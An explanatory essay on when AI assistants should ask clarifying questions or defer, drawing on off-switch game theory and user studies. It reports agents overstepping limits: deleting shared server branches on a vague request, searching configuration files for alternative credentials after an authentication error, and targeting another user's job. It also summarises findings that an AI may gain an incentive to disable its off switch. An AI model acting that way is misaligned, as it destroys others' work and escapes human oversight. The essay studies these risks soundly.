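# How users react to AI assistants that ask clarifying questions, and whether those reactions push developers away from deference

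## Asking, deferring and acting alone: the terms and the argument

An AI assistant is a program that responds to requests in ordinary language, and an AI agent is an assistant that can also act for its user, such as by running commands, sending email, or changing or deleting files. Users often leave out information the assistant needs. The assistant can then ask for it, act on its best guess, or do something that is easy to undo. Users' reactions to these questions matter to developers. They also matter for AI safety, because some people worry that users' impatience will lead companies to build assistants that act alone when they should check first.

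Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to clean up the old branches of a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. A branch is a separate line of work that someone starts to try out a change, then later merges into the main code or forgets about. "Old" might mean untouched for a month or for two years. It might include branches with unfinished work, or only those whose changes have already been merged. Many branches also exist both on the programmer's machine and on a server the team shares, and it is unclear whether the programmer wants both copies cleaned up. This is an *under-specified request*, meaning one that leaves open something that would change the right response.

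The agent can ask whether the programmer means only the local copies or also the ones on the server. The programmer can answer in a few words, but the question interrupts their work, or the agent waits a long time if they have gone to lunch.

Or it can guess, by listing the branches on the server and deleting those whose names fit a pattern. This has happened at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's post about its coding agent, includes the case among examples adapted from an internal incident log. Anthropic wants its software to block such a command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

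The agent can also archive the branches. It attaches a permanent label to the last state of each one, takes the branch off the active list, and reports what it moved, so that the programmer can restore any of them with a command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, recommends much the same when a user wants an inbox cleaned up. The assistant should archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. An agent that archives is still guessing, and it can still annoy a colleague who was using one of the branches, but its mistakes are easier to undo, provided that somebody reads the report.

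### What kind of asking

A *clarifying question* is one that an assistant asks its user, before or during a task, to learn what the user wants. Asking whether the server copies count is an example. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives two more. An agent building a daily sales report asks which time zone defines a business day, and an agent working on a checkout page asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Programming skill can't answer either question, but old records might. The agents modelled in the paper can search for the answer before asking anyone, or work on other parts of the task while they wait for a reply.

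A *permission request* asks the user to approve or refuse a specific action that the agent has already chosen. By default, Claude Code sends one before it runs a command or modifies a file. In the branch case, it would show the programmer the delete command and wait for a yes or a no. Permission requests and clarifying questions both interrupt the user for an answer, but they catch different mistakes. Anthropic describes agents that misjudge the scope of an action, for instance by mistaking a shared branch for their own. An agent making that mistake has no doubt about the action, so it would not ask a clarifying question. A permission request would still appear, because it is triggered by the type of action, whether or not the agent is in doubt. However, it works only if the programmer reads the command, and people who approve such prompts all day may stop reading them.

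A *help request* asks a person to do or supply something that the machine cannot, as when a robot asks a passer-by to press a lift button. If the server rejects the coding agent's login, the agent needs the programmer to sign in, even if it has no doubt about which branches the programmer wants deleted. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking for help, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials that might work.

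*Deference* is leaving a decision to a responsible human when the system is uncertain, instead of acting on its own best guess. An agent can defer by asking a clarifying question, by requesting permission, or by leaving the doubtful branches alone and telling the programmer so. The archiving agent defers in part, because it decides by itself to tidy the list but leaves the irreversible deletion to the programmer. The responsible human may not be the user. In a third incident from Anthropic's log, a user said only "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the computing job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. With branches on a shared server, the person who ought to decide may be the colleague who wrote the code, and the user's approval would not be enough.

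*Over-asking* is asking a question when the expected benefit of the answer is smaller than the burden of the question, and *under-asking* is failing to ask when the benefit is larger. *Selective clarification* means asking only when the answer would change what the system does. Developers recognise over-asking as a fault. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, lists asking more clarifying questions than a simple agentic task needs among the habits that make Claude "more annoying and less useful". Even an ambiguous request does not always call for a question. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that an experienced user may know that a query is ambiguous and still prefer one useful answer based on assumptions to a delay.

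### Many questions and no deference

An agent might respond to the branch request by asking whether the summary should be a table or a list, whether to order it alphabetically or by date, and whether to put the branch names in bold. Once the programmer has answered, it deletes forty branches from the team's server without warning.

An assistant that asks the user about every trivial decision but makes the only consequential one itself would seem very attentive if judged by the number of questions it asks. Another agent could work all day, filling in dozens of small details without asking, and stop only once, before touching work that belongs to other people. It would score close to zero on any count of clarifying questions, even though it defers where deferring matters.

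Sturgeon and colleagues draw the same distinction in their tests, scoring asking clarifying questions and deferring important decisions as separate behaviours. To test asking, they give an assistant a query that lacks a crucial piece of information and deduct four points out of ten if its questions miss the most critical unknown. The agent with the questions about bold type would lose those points. To test deferring, they have a simulated user ask the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and say that the answer will settle the matter. This test concerns advice in a chat, so it only loosely resembles the branch case. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, is closer to that case. It pairs scenarios in which the agent should stop with variants in which it should go ahead, and the agent can execute its actions in both.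 An agent that asks every time fails the variants in which it should go ahead, so the pairing separates asking often from asking when the action depends on the answer.

A change in how often assistants ask questions is therefore weak evidence about deference unless we know which questions they started or stopped asking.

### Why safety researchers want machines to defer

The basic argument for deference is that people make mistakes when they tell a machine what to pursue, and a machine that checks when unsure gives them a chance to notice before it does harm. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents this as a small mathematical model. A robot can take an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot's goal is to maximize *U*, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*. It can act at once, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields zero,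 or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

A rational human allows the action when *U* is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. The robot's incentive to wait, over its next best option, is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. To put invented numbers on the branch case: the agent gives an 80% chance that deleting is what the programmer wants, worth 10, and a 20% chance that it destroys someone's work, worth −30. Deleting at once has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. Doing nothing has a value of 0. Waiting for the programmer has an expected value of 8, because the programmer would veto the bad case, so Δ is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is above zero whenever the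 robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

The incentive to defer comes from uncertainty. A robot that is sure of *U* learns nothing from the human's decision, and if it also expects the human to make occasional mistakes, it does better by its own estimate to bypass them. This is a safety concern because a machine can be sure and wrong. Anthropic similarly argues in its constitution for Claude that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values it is unaware of, so people need enough oversight to find and correct these errors. People may also be getting fewer chances to do so. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of how people's interactions with agents go wrong, notes that agents that keep working without input at each step leave users fewer opportunities to intervene before an action takes effect.

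The model has limits that matter for commercial products. It assumes that the human chooses fairly well, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the counterexample of a driverless car carrying a toddler, which should not offer the child an off switch. It also assumes that waiting has no downside, so the human never loses patience or stops using the robot. Even under that assumption, more deference can make the robot less useful. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a designer who builds the robot for an unknown customer, the robot creates the most value if its uncertainty matches the evidence. If the designer makes it less certain than that, it is more willing to wait but less valuable to the customer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a follow-up, similarly describes how a robot with too much uncertainty has a strong incentive to hand over the decision and becomes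 too inefficient to be useful. By the safety researchers' own model, then, asking somewhat fewer questions would sometimes be an improvement. They are concerned about designers who make the robot too certain, and about whether the market rewards that error.

### The argument from commercial pressure

The case for thinking that it does has four premises.

1. Users penalise asking.
2. The penalty enters the signals that developers use.
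3. Developers respond to those signals.
4. The response removes questions that were worth asking.

The conclusion is that commercial pressure works against deference. Each premise could be false while the others are true, and each would be false for different reasons.

*Users penalise asking.* A penalty here is anything that counts against the assistant, such as a lower rating, an abandoned task, a switch to a competitor or a setting that turns the questions off. The test should compare an assistant that asks with one that guesses, and include the results of wrong guesses. A programmer may be annoyed by a question about server branches but, a week later, still prefer the agent that asked it to one that deleted them. If users on the whole rate or choose the asking assistant at least as highly once they have seen the results, the premise is false. It could also be partly true. Users might penalise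 questions about bold type but welcome the one about the server, in which case the market would push developers toward selective clarification and the rest of the argument would have little support.

*The penalty enters the signals that developers use.* The two main routes are *preference training*, which trains a model toward the responses that human or machine judges prefer in comparisons, and *product metrics*, the quantities a company tracks to judge its product, such as tasks completed, users retained or interventions per session. Irritation that affects neither has no effect on what developers do. The premise also fails if the signals reflect the harm from wrong guesses at least as well as the annoyance of questions. Wrong guesses can show up as restored files, angry support tickets and cancelled contracts. Much depends on timing, because a question annoys the user immediately, while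 a bad deletion may be discovered only after the response has been rated.

*Developers respond to those signals.* This premise could be false, since developers might see the numbers and still follow a written policy, or business customers might insist on checks that individual users find tiresome. Evidence for the premise has to connect a fall in the number of questions to ratings, usage or revenue. The fall alone is not enough, because models also need to ask less when they infer more from context, as do agents that can look up the answer in a project's history. If a developer saw users object to questions and kept the questions anyway, that would count against the premise.

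*The response removes questions that were worth asking.* Suppose a company makes its assistant ask fewer questions because users complained. The premise is false if the company cuts only needless questions, since users are then better off and nobody has lost any oversight. It is also false if the company replaces a useful question with something that protects the user equally well, such as archiving instead of deleting. The premise is true if the assistant stops asking the question about the server as well as the one about bold type. This could happen unintentionally, for example if training reduces all questions because the training signal doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

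This last premise has to link asking to deferring, because the first three are about questions in general and the conclusion is about deference. Permission requests need separate treatment because a company could keep every clarifying question and still let its agent delete branches without approval. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument fails, since companies might build agents that act alone because customers pay for saved labour, however those customers feel about questions. Any pressure against deference may also be weaker than the pressure towards it from liability or from past mistakes such as a deleted branch.

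## When a question is worth what it costs

Long before chatbots, software designers were weighing whether a program should ask what its user wanted or guess. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that ran alongside the email and calendar software Outlook. When someone opened a message that seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut could fill in an appointment for them to check, ask whether they wanted one, or leave them to open the calendar themselves. The interface was *mixed-initiative*, meaning that either the person or the program could start the next step.

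LookOut chose between these options by expected utility. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Call it *g*. Each option has two utilities, one for the case where the user wants the service and one for the case where they don't. The expected utility of acting is then

EU(act) = *g* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *g*) × u(act, unwanted)

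and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. The program takes whichever option comes out highest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.85 and 0.6 in those two cases, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.8. Doing nothing is then best while *g* is below about 31%, asking is best between 31% and 80%, and acting is best above 80%. If the user is busy, and a question about an action they don't want is worth only 0.4, asking is best only between 47% and 73%. The program stays quiet more often, but it also acts in some cases where it used to ask. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm to someone who is concentrating, which raises the threshold for acting again. Whether the program should act on its own more often when the user is busy therefore depends on whether needless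 questions or unwanted actions bother them more.

LookOut was also designed to make its questions less disruptive. Users spent more time on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so the program waited longer before offering help with them. Unanswered questions disappeared on their own, and users could set the thresholds for asking and acting.

### A rule for asking instead of guessing

A coding agent that has accepted a task usually has to do something, so its choice is mostly between asking and guessing. A simple rule for making that choice needs only four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *q* the chance that an answer prevents the error, *L* the loss from the error, and *c* the loss from asking, including the wait for a reply.

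Guessing has an expected cost of *pL*. Asking costs *c* whatever the answer is, and the error still happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected cost of asking is *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. That is less than *pL* when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

The rule assumes that an answer never turns a right guess into a wrong one.

Suppose the agent with the old branches has a 20% chance of guessing wrong about which ones to remove, and a wrong guess takes 30 minutes to repair. A question takes 2 minutes of the programmer's time, and the answer prevents the error 90% of the time. The expected time lost is 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes if the agent guesses and 2 + (0.2 × 0.1 × 30) = 2.6 minutes if it asks, so it should ask.

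The assistant could also archive the branches. If somebody can then undo a mistake in 5 minutes, the expected time lost is 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute. That is less than for either guessing or asking, as long as somebody notices the mistake in time.

The rule also explains why uncertainty alone is not enough reason to ask. If the agent has no idea whether the programmer wants a table or a list, *p* is 50%, but a wrong choice might take only a minute to fix, so asking would save an expected 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 minutes and take 2 minutes. An error that has a 2% chance of happening and would waste ten hours is worth asking about, because asking would save an expected 0.02 × 0.9 × 600 = 10.8 minutes. An agent that asked whenever its uncertainty passed some fixed level could get both cases wrong, asking about the format but not about the ten-hour error.

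But the agent has to use its own estimate of *p*, which may be bad. If the real chance of error is 20% but the agent puts it at 2%, it values the question at about half a minute and skips it, when the question was worth 5.4 minutes. The rule doesn't correct for this overconfidence, so the agent can skip a useful question before the user has had any chance to react to it.

*PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that assist people with continuing tasks, includes a method with a similar rule. The robot asks when the estimated probability that a question is needed exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. This is the rule above with *q* set to 1, which assumes that every answer prevents the error it was meant to prevent.

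Chat assistants have more options than coding agents do. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues compare replies by how useful they are and how much mental effort they demand of the user. If someone asks whether their outfit suits an event, the chatbot can say yes, ask what the dress code is, ask a long series of questions, or hedge with an answer that covers every dress code and fabric. Hedging saves the user from answering a question, but reading a page about fabrics may take longer than typing "black tie".

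The same researchers also give a rough idea of how often *p* is large enough to matter. They used a language model to classify 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and it marked more than 23% as missing something critical to a good answer. This is not an estimate of *p*, because a chatbot may still guess the missing fact correctly, and the figure depends on how accurately the model classified the queries.

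### When the loss falls on someone else

The repository example adds up everyone's minutes. Suppose most of the branches belong to colleagues, so that of the 30 minutes lost to a wrong guess, the user loses 5 and the colleagues lose 25. The question now saves the user an expected 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.9 minutes but still takes 2 minutes of their time, which leaves them 1.1 minutes worse off. It also saves the colleagues an expected 4.5 minutes, so the team as a whole, including the user, is 3.4 minutes better off.

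So a user can rationally resent a question that benefits the people it affects as a group. This matters for the first of the four premises, that users penalise asking. In this case, seeing what wrong guesses do wouldn't change the user's mind, because the user has made no mistake. Even a patient user with perfect information would rate the guessing agent higher. An employer who pays for the whole team's time has a reason to count all 30 minutes, so it matters whether developers listen to the user or to the company that buys the licence.

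The formal accounts mostly leave out third parties. Horvitz defines the value of an automated action as its value "for the user", Herlihy et al. have the chatbot maximise the user's utility, and the off-switch game includes only one human. A designer could easily add third parties' losses to *L*, but an assistant that learns *L* from its users' reactions would leave them out.

Archiving avoids some of this conflict. If the user has to undo the mistakes, archiving takes an expected 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute of their time, the same as a careless guess. The user then has no selfish reason to prefer the guess, and the colleagues save 5 minutes. This result depends on the numbers chosen. If restoring a branch took 10 minutes, the user would again prefer the guess.

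### When the answer does little good

If we count everyone's time again but lower *q* from 0.9 to 0.3, the question saves an expected 0.2 × 0.3 × 30 = 1.8 minutes but takes 2. Asking therefore uses 6.2 minutes on average and guessing uses 6, so guessing is now better. The two are equal when *q* is one third.

A value of *q* as low as 0.3 is plausible. The programmer may not know whether a colleague still needs a branch, and may say yes just to get on with the day. The agent may have asked about the wrong thing, such as the age of the branches when the real doubt is about the server. People also pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times, and this habituation lowers *q* further.

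Each needless question takes 2 minutes and may also make the user a little less likely to read the next one, so a developer who removes needless questions could raise the value of those that remain. But if an agent has asked so much that nobody reads its questions, even the one about the server may fail the test, and a developer who looks only at the current numbers would be right to drop it. Instead of guessing, the agent could then ask the colleague rather than the programmer, or list the branches with the name of whoever last worked on each, so that the programmer quickly notices if something is wrong.

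### Why an uncertain agent gains by deferring

In the previous section's branch example, the off-switch game gave waiting for the programmer an expected value 6 higher than deleting at once. That difference is the chance of a bad deletion times the loss from it, *p* × *L*, or 0.2 × 30. The off-switch game with a rational human is a special case of the asking rule, in which the answer is always right and asking does not reduce the payoff.

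Waiting gains less if the programmer makes mistakes. If they approve every good deletion but veto a bad one only with probability *q*, the gain is 6*q*, which is *p* × *q* × *L* again. Vetoing good deletions as well reduces the gain further. If the programmer gives the wrong answer 10% of the time in both directions, waiting is worth 6.6 instead of 8, still well above the 2 from deleting at once. Waiting stops being better when they are wrong about 43% of the time.

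Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out a smoother version. Their human approves an action of value *U* with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

so mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. Near zero, the human approves all good actions and no bad ones, and at very high values approval is close to a coin toss. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

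Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely approval becomes as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The σ² term is the benefit of the human's judgement. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human tells good actions from bad ones. The |μ| term is what the robot would expect to lose if it were overruled at random, for example by a power cut. When Δ is negative, the robot acts without waiting if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative.

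So whether the robot defers depends on how its doubt compares with the human's reliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot without doubt won't defer to a fallible human.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example of Stuart Russell's that shows more clearly how small the gain can get. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking outright is worth 10 and proposing it to her is worth 18. If Rob believes that the value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, and so is 90% sure she'll like it, booking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5. The theorem holds in both cases, but the gain from proposing drops from 8 to 0.5.

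Neth objects that Rob may mishear the answer. With the same numbers, the uncertain Rob should still propose the hotel unless he would mistake a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 31% of the time. The limit for the confident Rob is about 1.2%. Similarly, if the proposal irritates Alice by one unit, the uncertain Rob should still ask and the confident Rob shouldn't, although the theorem favours deferring at any level of confidence when asking causes no irritation.

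*The Oversight Game* (2025) includes this burden explicitly. The human bears it every time the AI asks, whether they then let it go ahead or shut it down. With the original repository numbers, 100 questions would take 200 minutes of the user's time and prevent 18 errors that would have taken 540. That saves 340 minutes overall, but 82 of the questions change nothing, and the user remembers those as interruptions. The prevented errors leave much less of an impression.

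The argument can also fail in other ways. It relies on a result by the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation for someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update their beliefs correctly. Neth argues that real AI agents may not meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse information because it might be misleading, and an agent that knows it can update incorrectly may also have reason to refuse it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. A coding agent that has read every branch, and is waiting for a programmer who has read none, is in a similar position. But the programmer may know something that isn't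 in any of the branches, such as that a client wants the old version back, so it would be rash to conclude that the agent should delete them.

These models describe idealised agents. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules, but notes that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The idealised models are more useful as a standard for designers than as a prediction of what an assistant will do.

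### Asking less after learning more

If an agent learns what its user wants, *p* falls and fewer questions are worth asking. A good agent should therefore ask less often over time. An agent that has become overconfident will also ask less often, so it is difficult to tell the two apart.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, find a related pattern with orders. Their robot uses past orders to infer what the human wants, and may depart from a new order if it calculates that doing so would be better. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In simulations the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only those orders that are the best option. This improves results if the robot's model of the human is right. If the model omits something the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it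 should. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that asks for help less and less often but remains cautious about anything new. The agent assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works, and it can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human. A 95% pessimistic agent starts with the most probable hypothesis and adds the next most probable until the set's total probability reaches 95%. It then looks for the plan that does best under whichever hypothesis in the set is worst for that plan.

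Before each step, the agent decides whether to use that plan or defer to the mentor. It randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true. It defers if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if every available plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible.

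Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero over time, while the agent's performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's. They also prove that an agent that is pessimistic enough will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before. Suppose the event is the agent destroying a colleague's only copy of some work. One of the agent's hypotheses fits everything it has observed but adds that all reward stops forever if this event occurs. No observation can refute that hypothesis, because the event has never occurred. As long as the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering it, any plan that destroys the copy has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent will choose another plan or, if there is none, call the mentor.

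A user of this agent would see it gradually stop asking questions, but it would remain as careful about the unprecedented deletion as on its first day. A falling rate of questions therefore does not by itself show a loss of deference. The construction has serious limits as a model for products. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm except for very simple cases, and their proofs cover the long run without bounding how long that is. The agent's hypotheses must also include the true one.

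The agent also needs a mentor it can learn from. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents that can make irreparable mistakes and may consult a mentor a limited number of times. They show that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of deciding is regular enough to learn, there is an algorithm whose rate of questions and shortfall in performance both approach zero.

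A coding agent can probably learn a team's naming conventions from earlier answers. It probably can't learn whether a colleague secretly depends on an old branch, because earlier answers contain no pattern that would reveal this. To find out whether an agent that has stopped asking about names still asks about what it can't learn this way, one would have to test it on unfamiliar tasks where a mistake would be serious.

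### Whether acting reversibly is deference

Horvitz recommends limiting the harm from poor guesses and, when the system is uncertain, "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. When it could, it filled in the appointment and waited for the user to edit and save it.

The filled-in appointment is a good example of why reversible action should count as deference. LookOut acted on its best guess, but the user still decided whether there would be an appointment, since they could see the proposal and reject it by closing a window. They had much the same veto as the human in the off-switch game, except that the work was already done when they used it.

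By contrast, suppose the coding agent archives the team's branches on a Friday evening and posts its report in a channel that few people read. One of the branches feeds an automatic job that publishes a price list every Saturday, and the job fails. On Monday somebody restores the branch with a single command, but customers have already ordered at the old prices. Although the agent's action was reversible, it wasn't deference, because nobody had decided to remove the branch and the agent guessed, treating silence as consent.

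In the repository example, whether archiving is better than asking depends on how likely the team is to notice a mistake. If the team catches a mistake in time with probability *r*, and otherwise loses the full 30 minutes, archiving loses an average of 0.2 × (5*r* + 30(1 − *r*)), or 6 − 5*r*, minutes. This is less than the time lost by asking only if *r* is above 68%. Mistakes also become harder to undo over time as other work comes to depend on them. Even if the team always notices, archiving is worse than asking once the repair takes more than 13 minutes.

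It seems reasonable to count a reversible action as deference if the person responsible learns of it while they can still easily undo it. On that view, the agent that archives branches and reports to the programmer has deferred on the programmer's own branches, but it has deferred on the colleagues' branches only if the report reaches them too.

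## How people respond when a chat assistant or search engine asks first

The first of the four premises, that users penalise assistants for asking questions, is easiest to test on questions the assistant asks before answering. Such a question delays less work than one from an agent that stops halfway through a job, because the assistant hasn't started yet. In experiments on these early questions, most people didn't mind answering a few if they were relevant, and some liked the assistant better for asking. People did mind irrelevant questions, and they may also mind having to answer many.

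### Two questions before the answer

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 180 people. Each participant made three everyday decisions from a pool of six: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting a flat in Chicago, buying a car, and arranging dinner for a group of friends. For each decision, they read a brief with three firm requirements, sent the assistant a request written by the researchers, and received a reply of about 200 words. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences that the brief left open. In the lock scenario, for instance, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the participant would rather install it themselves or pay a fitter.

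The researchers assembled the replies from prepared paragraphs so they could control the mistakes. Each participant saw three replies, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. A faulty reply about the lock might respect the participant's wish to install it themselves but recommend a model whose mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch this by comparing the reply with the brief. They then either accepted the reply unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask for.

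| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Mean time reviewing a reply | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies where the participant named the mistake | 38% | 30% |

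Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the last one.

Participants who answered questions rated the effort at only 2.8 out of 7 and the usefulness of each question at about 8 out of 10. These stated opinions go against the premise that users dislike clarifying questions, at least when there are two well-chosen ones. Zheng and colleagues cite similar findings from health conversations. They also cite a study by Jung and colleagues in which questions could raise trust and confidence but also demand more mental effort.

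It is less clear that people liked being asked. The assistant used their answers, so someone who wanted to install the lock themselves got a reply that suited them. In the group that got no questions, the software chose between the options at random. Participants asked for changes because of personal preference after 19% of replies given without questions and 11% of replies that followed questions. A real assistant would usually guess better than chance, and one that guessed well might satisfy people as much as one that asked.

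Participants also rated the replies before the researchers revealed the mistakes. Two thirds of the replies in each group were faulty, but nobody had to live with the consequences, such as waiting two weeks for a bracket or paying a larger deposit. The satisfaction scores therefore measure how people felt about the conversation and the reply before acting on either. Ratings of single replies collected for training have the same limitation.

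### Feeling understood and checking less

Participants who had answered questions spent about a third less time reviewing the reply, and the drop was similar when the reply was correct (from 75.5 to 53.3 seconds). Some of this drop could be harmless, since someone who has just thought about how to install a lock may read a paragraph on it faster. The participants also earned a fixed fee, so some may have hurried to make up for the time they had spent on the questions. Still, those who had answered questions accepted a third more of the faulty replies.

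When the assistant asked questions, participants' acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct replies and 13 for faulty ones. The gap between the two stayed about the same, at 22 points without questions and 24 with them, so participants were no worse at telling good replies from bad. They seem to have become more willing to accept whatever reply followed. Whether this helps users depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong. If 90 out of 100 replies are correct, users would accept about 14 more correct replies and one more faulty one. If two thirds are faulty, as in the experiment, they would accept five more correct replies and nine more faulty ones. It also depends on how much harm each mistake does, since rejecting a correct reply might waste a minute, while signing the wrong lease could be expensive.

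The most interesting comparison is between two kinds of error within the group that answered questions. The assistant asked these participants about only two of the three topics in each scenario. One of their two faulty replies had a mistake in a topic the assistant had asked about (a near error), and the other had a mistake in the topic it had left out (a far error). For example, the late mounting bracket is a near error if the assistant asked who should install the lock, but a far error if it asked only about the type of lock and guest access. Each of the 18 mistakes was a near error for some participants and a far error for others, so the result can't come from one set of mistakes being easier to spot.

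When a reply contained a near error, participants accepted it unchanged 60% of the time and named the mistake 23% of the time. For far errors, the figures were 43% and 37%, close to the 39% and 38% for faulty replies in the group that was asked no questions. Almost all of the extra acceptance was therefore in the topics the assistant had asked about. If people had just been in a hurry, they would probably have missed more of the far errors too.

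Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. In ordinary conversation, when one person asks a question and acts on the answer, it is a sign that the matter is settled, so people may stop checking it. Or people may only skim a paragraph that follows their own choice because it looks tailored to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the paragraphs with near errors followed the participant's choice, while those with far errors followed an option that the software had picked at random. On either explanation, when the assistant seemed to have understood people's preference, they took this as a sign that it had also got the rest of the topic right.

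People may not be aware of this effect. Of the participants who answered questions, 81% agreed that the questions made them trust the final reply more, yet the two groups scored similarly on a standard scale of trust in the assistant. Of all 180 participants, 143 said they always or often check details themselves when they work with AI.

The study gives weaker evidence on whether people missed the mistakes or noticed them and let them pass. After the researchers explained each mistake, participants said they had noticed it in 50% of the faulty replies without questions and 40% of those with questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who said they had noticed a mistake had still left the faulty paragraph alone 24% of the time. The study also used only mistakes that people can find without outside help. In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement but only one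 caught a factual error that contradicted a source, so the main study left out factual errors.

The asking rule from the previous section has no term for this loss of scrutiny. We can add one. Let *e* be the chance that the assistant makes some other mistake, *s* the increase in the chance that the user lets it through after answering a question, and *M* the loss if they do. Asking is then worthwhile only when

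*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + *e* × *s* × *M*

If the assistant makes another mistake 20% of the time, the mistake wastes an hour, and *s* is 0.13, as in the experiment, then the last term is 0.2 × 0.13 × 60, or about 1.6 minutes. That is nearly as much as the 2 minutes the question takes. The question is still worth asking if it prevents an expected loss of 5.4 minutes, but not if it prevents a loss of only 3. The value of *s* is very uncertain, and for far errors it may be close to zero.

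In the branch example, a programmer who has just told the agent to leave the server alone might look less closely at its list of local branches and miss one with unfinished work. This is a guess, because the experiment was about advice on purchases and trips. If it is right, a clarifying question could make a later permission request less effective as a check.

The result also complicates the argument from commercial pressure. An assistant that asked two pleasant questions got higher satisfaction and fewer requests for changes than the assistant that asked none, but made just as many serious mistakes. A company that looked only at satisfaction might add such questions, and its users would then exercise less control over the decisions that matter, even though the assistant asked them more.

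### Letters with and without follow-up questions

Participants in that experiment made hypothetical choices about a lock or a flat, using a brief someone else had written. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), people requested a document of their own choosing, up to about a page long. One wanted a divorce letter to a cat, and another wanted an email to a friend they hadn't spoken to for 20 years after a fight. Tix's website always asked three follow-up questions. It then generated one version from the request and the answers and another from the request alone, and showed them side by side in random order.

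For 71 documents by 65 people, the version written after the model asked questions was preferred 41 times and the other version 25 times, with no preference in five cases. Tix gives a p-value of 0.028, which appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.07, so the evidence for a preference is suggestive but not firm. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because only the model that wrote the version with questions was told to include "creative original insights".

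Participants could then refine either document with further instructions, and did so in 36 cases. Afterwards the version with questions led by only 18 to 13, and by 13 to 12 on which document would be more useful. People who are willing to correct a draft seem able to get much the same letter without answering questions first. Drafting first is also almost as deferential as asking first because, as with LookOut's filled-in appointment, nothing happens until the user approves the draft.

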